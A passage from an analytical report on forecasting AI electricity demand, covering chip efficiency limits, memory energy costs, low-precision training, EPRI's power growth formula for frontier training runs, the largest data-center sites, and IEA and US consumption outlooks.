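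With a 200-fold ceiling and an initial improvement rate of 40% a year in 2023, efficiency would rise 6.7-fold by 2030, compared with 10.5-fold at a constant 40%. The rate would fall to 24% by 2030 and average 31% a year over the seven years. The rule used for this slowdown is a modeling convenience, and chip efficiency may not follow it. Still, it shows that a ceiling that would take 16 years to reach at a constant 40% could affect a forecast for 2030.

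### The energy cost of moving data

The ceiling covers only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. Ho and colleagues leave out the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory chips, which is now about 80 picojoules for a 16-bit number, over 500 times the energy of one 16-bit operation. Sending the same number across the processor takes about 10 picojoules. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy per byte of reading from memory on the processor itself at about a hundredth of that for separate memory.

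Chips avoid most of this energy use by reusing each number. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations on 134 million numbers, so a chip could in principle do about 8,000 operations for each number it reads. Training consists largely of such multiplications. There is much less reuse when a model answers a single user, because the chip reads all the model's weights for each new token and does only about two operations with each weight.

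In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a program that read memory almost as fast as possible on three Nvidia H200s, which have the same 700-watt rating as the H100. The memory drew 248 watts on average, about 35% of the rating. At the measured speed of 4.52 terabytes per second, that is 6.9 picojoules per bit. A workload that drew the full 700 watts at this memory speed would become only 2.8 times as efficient if the rest of the chip used no energy.

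Memory is also improving slowly. Olgun and colleagues' model predicts that HBM4, the next generation, will use 0% to 6% less energy per bit at full speed than the HBM3E in the H200. Larger savings seem possible if designers give up capacity. *RPU* (2026) proposes a memory stack that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, compared with a reported 3.44 for HBM3E, but it would hold only 768 megabytes and cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

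At the efficiency ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic, an operation would take about 0.0034 picojoules. If fetching a number from memory still took 80 picojoules, the chip would have to use each number about 23,000 times before arithmetic took as much energy as memory. Real systems will probably fall well short of the ceiling unless memory becomes more efficient too.

### The limit to narrower formats

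Each halving of the number of bits used to represent a number gives a one-time gain in efficiency. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 16 and widely use 8 bits for training, and the newest chips support 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so there is little room for further cuts.

Language models can be trained mostly at 4 bits, though training can fail if no layers are kept at higher precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model trained mostly at 4 bits on several trillion tokens, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. With every layer at 4 bits, training of the smaller model broke down after 300 billion tokens, even with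 the best method. When the last 15% of layers were kept at 16 bits, both models finished training, with training error about 1.2% higher than in full 16-bit training for the smaller model and 0.8% higher for the larger one. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short runs do not reliably show which method will work best in long ones.

Those 16-bit layers considerably reduce the efficiency gain. On the B200, a 4-bit operation takes a quarter of the energy of a 16-bit one at peak. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, total energy use falls to 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.36 of the original, a 2.8-fold gain instead of 4-fold.

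This limits how long a forecaster can use EPRI's high rate of 52% a year, which includes one doubling over five years from 8-bit training. Sustaining that rate for another five years would take a second doubling, from 4-bit training, and the five years after that would take a third, from 2-bit training. The ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ already assumes 4-bit operations, so a forecaster should not add the gain from narrower formats to it.

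### Reversible, analog and optical computing

Three kinds of hardware fall outside the CMOS ceiling, but none had shown a large advantage over the best AI chips by late 2026.

Reversible logic avoids erasing information, so Landauer's limit does not apply to it. To save energy in practice, a reversible chip must also raise and lower its voltages gradually and recover the charge for the next operation. The London company Vaire tested such a chip, Ice River, in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. That is a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, or about one year of progress at the 40% annual rate. The logic on Vaire's first test chip consisted of simple adders and shift registers, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*.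 Gradual voltage changes make the circuits slow, so matching an ordinary chip's speed would take more hardware and raise the cost.

Analog chips can multiply numbers inside the memory that stores them, which saves the energy of fetching them. Katti and colleagues list IBM's HERMES research chip at 2.5 trillion operations per joule in its high-precision mode and 9.8 trillion in its low-precision mode. They list the H100 at 5.65 trillion, but that is its sparse 8-bit figure, and its dense figure is 2.8 trillion. In its low-precision mode, HERMES is 3.5 times as efficient as the H100 and about level with Rubin at 8 bits. It uses an older 14-nanometer process, so a newer version might do better. However, its memory cells vary in behavior and store few weights for their size. Katti and colleagues do not expect such chips to work alongside Nvidia's in data centers soon.

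Optical chips calculate with light. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) lists the PACE accelerator at 4.2 trillion operations per joule without its lasers and 2.4 trillion with them, which is slightly below the H100's dense 8-bit peak. Much of the difficulty is converting signals between analog and digital form. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses a model in which the power of the readout converter doubles with each extra bit of precision. Conversion and modulation then dominate the chip's total energy use unless designers spread each conversion over many operations, lower the precision or convert less often.

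## Turning efficiency into a power forecast and checking it

Suppose a company wants to train a model in 100 days using 10²⁷ FLOP, about two and a half times the computation used for Grok 3. To estimate the power required, a forecaster also needs the speed of the chips, their utilization, and the watts the whole site draws per chip.

### One training run

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips together must perform

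10²⁷ FLOP ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 1.157 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

An H100 with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s achieves about 346 trillion at 35% utilization. The run therefore needs

1.157 × 10²⁰ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 334,000 H100s

EPRI estimates that a large cluster draws around 1,500 watts per H100, which brings the total to about 500 megawatts. Finishing in 50 days would take twice as many chips and twice the power. With B200s, the company would need about 147,000 chips, which would draw about 295 megawatts at EPRI's figure of close to 2,000 watts each.

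Grok 3's training run provides a rough check on the method. EPRI reports that xAI used at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days. At full utilization, those chips would have performed about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the estimate of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the training run implies 39% utilization, within EPRI's typical range. The check is weak if Epoch AI, which prepared the white paper for EPRI, calculated that estimate from the number of chips.

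### From the chip to the site

The chip is rated at 700 watts, less than half of the 1,500. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains general-purpose processors, networking and cooling equipment. The network between servers, the building's cooling and electrical losses account for the rest of the 1,500 watts.

For newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building. The product is 2.44, so the chips take about 40% of the site's power. The 1.4 is a "peak PUE", the ratio of the site's total power to its computing equipment's power when the site is running at its maximum. PUE is usually averaged over a year.

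EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per chip may be somewhat low for peak power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had 139 megawatts of IT power when it opened with about 100,000 H100s, or 1,390 watts per chip before cooling. A peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would raise that to between 1,670 and 1,950 watts per chip, and would raise the 500-megawatt figure for the run to between 560 and 650 megawatts.

Operators have little left to save in these overheads. The industry's average PUE fell from 2.2 to 1.55 between 2010 and 2022, which cut the energy for a given amount of computing by 30%. Google's average is now 1.1, so reaching a perfect PUE of 1 would save only 9% of its energy. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that companies once saved energy by moving from inefficient server rooms to modern data centers, whereas the big AI developers started in modern ones. Server overhead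 is larger, but eliminating it would at most halve the power, which EPRI equates to two or three years of chip improvement. EPRI's growth forecast holds overheads and utilization constant.

### The growth formula

If overheads and utilization stay constant, a run's computation is proportional to power × efficiency × duration. Dividing by the last two gives the power, and the same relation holds for yearly growth factors:

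power growth = compute growth ÷ (duration growth × efficiency growth)

EPRI's example uses computation growing 4-fold a year, training runs lengthening by 26% and chips becoming 40% more efficient:

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27

The power used by frontier training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. The estimate matches this partly by luck, because its 26% yearly growth in training duration comes from a broad set of notable models since 2010. Frontier models' training durations have grown about 50% a year since 2018, and using that figure lowers the estimate to 1.9-fold a year.

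EPRI assumes that each year through 2030, computation grows 4.2-fold, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, and efficiency improves by 33–52%. It expects training runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year. Many frontier runs already last about 100 days, and at 26% growth a year they would reach 400 days in six years. EPRI cites a calculation that no run should exceed 14 to 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. The pressure to release new models every few months probably keeps the maximum below that.

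EPRI drew random values from these ranges many times and combined them using the formula. In the median result, power grew 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of results fell between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. EPRI concludes that the largest run will need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030.

The white paper is inconsistent about the starting point. Its main text gives a baseline of around 100 megawatts in early 2025, but its appendix derives about 80 megawatts from a trend line through the largest models. Only the lower figure reproduces the published range, because 80 megawatts × 2.2⁵ is 4.1 gigawatts and 80 megawatts × 2.9⁵ is 16.4 gigawatts. Starting from 100 megawatts would give 5 to 21 gigawatts.

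### Which inputs matter most

With computation growing 4.2-fold and duration 15% a year, the two ends of EPRI's efficiency range give these results for 2030:

- 33% a year: 80 MW × (4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.33))⁵ ≈ 12.5 GW
- 52% a year: 80 MW × (4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.52))⁵ ≈ 6.4 GW

The table compares this with the effect of the other inputs. Each row changes one input and holds the others at their baseline values. The baseline is 80 megawatts, 4.2-fold computation growth, 42% efficiency growth and 15% duration growth, which together give 9.0 gigawatts.

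| Input | Range | Largest run in 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth per year | 3.6 to 4.9-fold | 4.2 to 19.5 GW | 4.7 |
| Efficiency growth per year | 52% to 33% | 6.4 to 12.5 GW | 1.9 |
| Power in early 2025 | 80 to 150 MW | 9.0 to 16.9 GW | 1.9 |
| Duration growth per year | 20% to 10% | 7.3 to 11.2 GW | 1.5 |

The 150 megawatts is EPRI's figure for the site where xAI trained Grok 3. Choosing between the trend line and the largest actual run therefore changes the forecast as much as the whole range of efficiency rates does. Power grows about 2.6-fold a year in this forecast, so a twofold error moves the date at which runs reach a given size by only eight or nine months.

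Growth in compute affects the forecast most, and it depends mainly on how much companies will spend. EPRI cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year. The Colossus cluster cost about $7 billion, and if the trend continues, clusters will cost hundreds of billions by 2030. EPRI considers 4-fold annual growth in compute feasible until 2030 but writes that it must slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s".

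### When better chips buy more computing

The formula treats its inputs as independent, but EPRI warns that they may not be. A company that can get only 500 megawatts will probably use all of it, however efficient its chips are. More efficient chips or a switch to 8-bit training would then let it train a larger model but would not reduce its power demand. Slower growth in training duration could also lead companies to accept less computation instead of building larger clusters.

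In the extreme case, the supply of electricity determines how fast power grows, and efficiency affects only how much computation that power can support. If power grew 2.2-fold and duration 15% a year, computation would grow 3.4-fold a year with 33% annual efficiency growth and 3.8-fold with 52%, but the forecast in gigawatts would be the same in both cases.

EPRI defends the formula on the grounds that computation has grown about 4-fold a year through many changes in the industry. Developers may also be unable to use a sudden gain in efficiency immediately, because larger runs need more training data and preliminary experiments. In 2025, EPRI cited companies' plans for much larger sites as evidence that power was not yet the limit.

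That evidence has since become more mixed. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of its 2026 report, describes slow grid connections and US developers planning their own gas-fired power plants. But Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably find the power, because energy costs little by comparison. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days with the help of gas turbines.

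A related argument is the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, reject it as an explanation of the current boom. They think demand is growing faster than efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, as it would even without the efficiency gains. But they also write that AI researchers often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, which is what EPRI worries about.

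A forecaster can avoid the problem by extrapolating power directly. EPRI does this as a second method and gets the historical growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, the bottom of its range. The power of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly, at 1.95-fold a year. Starting from 80 megawatts, that rate would give only 2.3 gigawatts in 2030.

### The largest sites and the largest runs

By late 2026 the largest data centers had grown enough to make gigawatt training runs possible. These are the record holders for IT power, with the planned records to 2028, as estimated by Epoch AI:

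| Date | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

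Epoch AI expects about 80% of the estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle needs about 1.24 gigawatts, including cooling, at the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Amazon.

EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest training run will need roughly 340 to 570 megawatts in November 2026, and New Carlisle could supply at least twice that. For May 2028 they imply 1.1 to 2.9 gigawatts. Fairwater, which would then be the largest site in the world, would have about 2.7 gigawatts including cooling, slightly less than the upper end of the forecast. The capacity of the largest site, including planned ones, also grows more slowly than the forecast, at about 1.6-fold a year from October 2026 to May 2028. At that rate it would reach about 6 gigawatts at the start of 2030, in the lower half of EPRI's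 range. Companies could still add larger projects, since Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started.

A site's capacity is an unreliable guide to how much power a single training run uses. Colossus 2 has three users: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Developers also use most of their research and development computing for experiments and unreleased models. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of it at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. A run can also be larger than any one site. Google has trained models across several data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a study of how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites.

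Power estimates for actual training runs are much older than the site data. Epoch AI estimates that training drew 19 megawatts for GPT-4 in 2023, 22 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 110 for Grok 3 in February 2025. Its series on frontier models ends in April 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.31 terawatt-hours for training Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. If training took 100 days, the average draw was about 130 megawatts. These figures fit EPRI's baseline, but they can't confirm the growth EPRI forecast after 2025.

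### AI data centers worldwide

For its forecast of total demand, EPRI assumed 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. Epoch AI later estimated about 30 gigawatts for the end of that year. Both figures are for the peak power of entire sites, but they differ in date and in the chips they include.

The 10-gigawatt figure is based on data from mid-2024 and early 2025. In mid-2024, Nvidia and Google chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, which at 1,500 watts each comes to 6 gigawatts. The research organization RAND estimated 10.7 gigawatts at the beginning of 2025. Epoch AI calculated the 30-gigawatt figure by adding up the rated power of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei since 2022 and multiplying by 2.5 for overheads. This assumes that every chip sold was installed and running at full load, and part of the last quarter's sales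 is extrapolated.

A year of growth at 64%, one of the rates EPRI considers, would raise 10 gigawatts to about 16. The larger allowance for overheads would raise that to about 19. The remaining 11 gigawatts probably come from the additional manufacturers, chips not yet in use, and faster sales than EPRI expected.

The forecast again depends heavily on the starting point. At 64% annual growth, 10 gigawatts at the start of 2025 becomes about 120 by 2030, but 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 becomes about 220. EPRI expected US AI capacity to exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030. A year later, Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, projected 100 gigawatts if the trend continued. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a RAND forecast of up to 327 gigawatts worldwide.

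These forecasts depend less on chip efficiency than those for training runs do. EPRI gets the 64% by dividing 2.3-fold growth in installed Nvidia computing by 1.4-fold growth in efficiency. Its other methods start from chip production or spending. Computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at similar rates, about 30% and 40% a year, so EPRI assumes that a dollar keeps buying about the same number of watts. EPRI estimates that $371 billion pays for about 10 gigawatts.

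### Electricity use and the IEA outlook

The IEA forecasts energy use instead of capacity. It estimates that all data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In the IEA's breakdown, as given by Our World in Data, use rises from 155 to 465 terawatt-hours at AI-focused sites and from 330 to 480 at other sites.

Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites in 2025. If growth continued at 50% a year, these sites would use nearly 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030. The IEA expects growth to slow because memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are in short supply, and because companies now depend on capital markets to finance construction. It sees more room for growth after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

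The IEA also reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while some newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

Some analysts consider the IEA's outlook conservative, and a recent US government-funded study forecasts much higher US demand. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and will use 649 in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. The IEA's 2025 report used a broadly similar method and projected about 430 for the United States in 2030. If the new US figure and the IEA's world total were both right, data centers in all other countries would use about 300 terawatt-hours in 2030. Those countries already used roughly 270 in 2025, if the US share was still the 45% the IEA had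 estimated earlier.

Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers by the power each draws, so they don't need to forecast operations per joule. In their market data, future high-end chips are converted into equivalents of an existing Nvidia chip by silicon area, assuming that power rises with area. In their scenarios, how hard the servers work affects power demand more than the number of chips does. Raising the utilization and idle power of servers that run trained models adds 133 terawatt-hours in 2030, while having 15% fewer AI chips subtracts 71.

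They convert 649 terawatt-hours into 148 gigawatts of grid connections by assuming that sites use half of their connection on average, so average demand would be 74 gigawatts. A planner who confused the two figures would be wrong by a factor of two, which is also how much the forecast for a training run varies across the full range of efficiency rates.

### The record of past extrapolations

Koomey and Masanet advise caution about all such projections, including the modest ones. Data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide. If that rate had continued, use would have risen sixfold by 2018. But operators focused on efficiency, growth slowed until 2010, and use hardly grew from 2010 to 2018. Koomey and Masanet think AI could follow a similar course if businesses don't earn enough from it or smaller models prove sufficient. They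 recommend planning for several scenarios.

The comparison has limits. Much of the earlier saving came from better-run buildings and more efficient data centers, and as Mytton notes, AI developers have already made those changes. Electricity use is also rising now. Across all data centers, it grew 17% in 2025, according to the IEA. Many of the sites that will determine demand in 2028 are already under construction.

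The forecast for 2030 is less certain. Using newer data, Smith and colleagues have already cut their estimate of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while expected revenue rose, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. Even their widest range assumes that current industry trends continue. It leaves out technological breakthroughs, market shifts and limits on grid power, so it does not cover a break in trend like the one after 2005.
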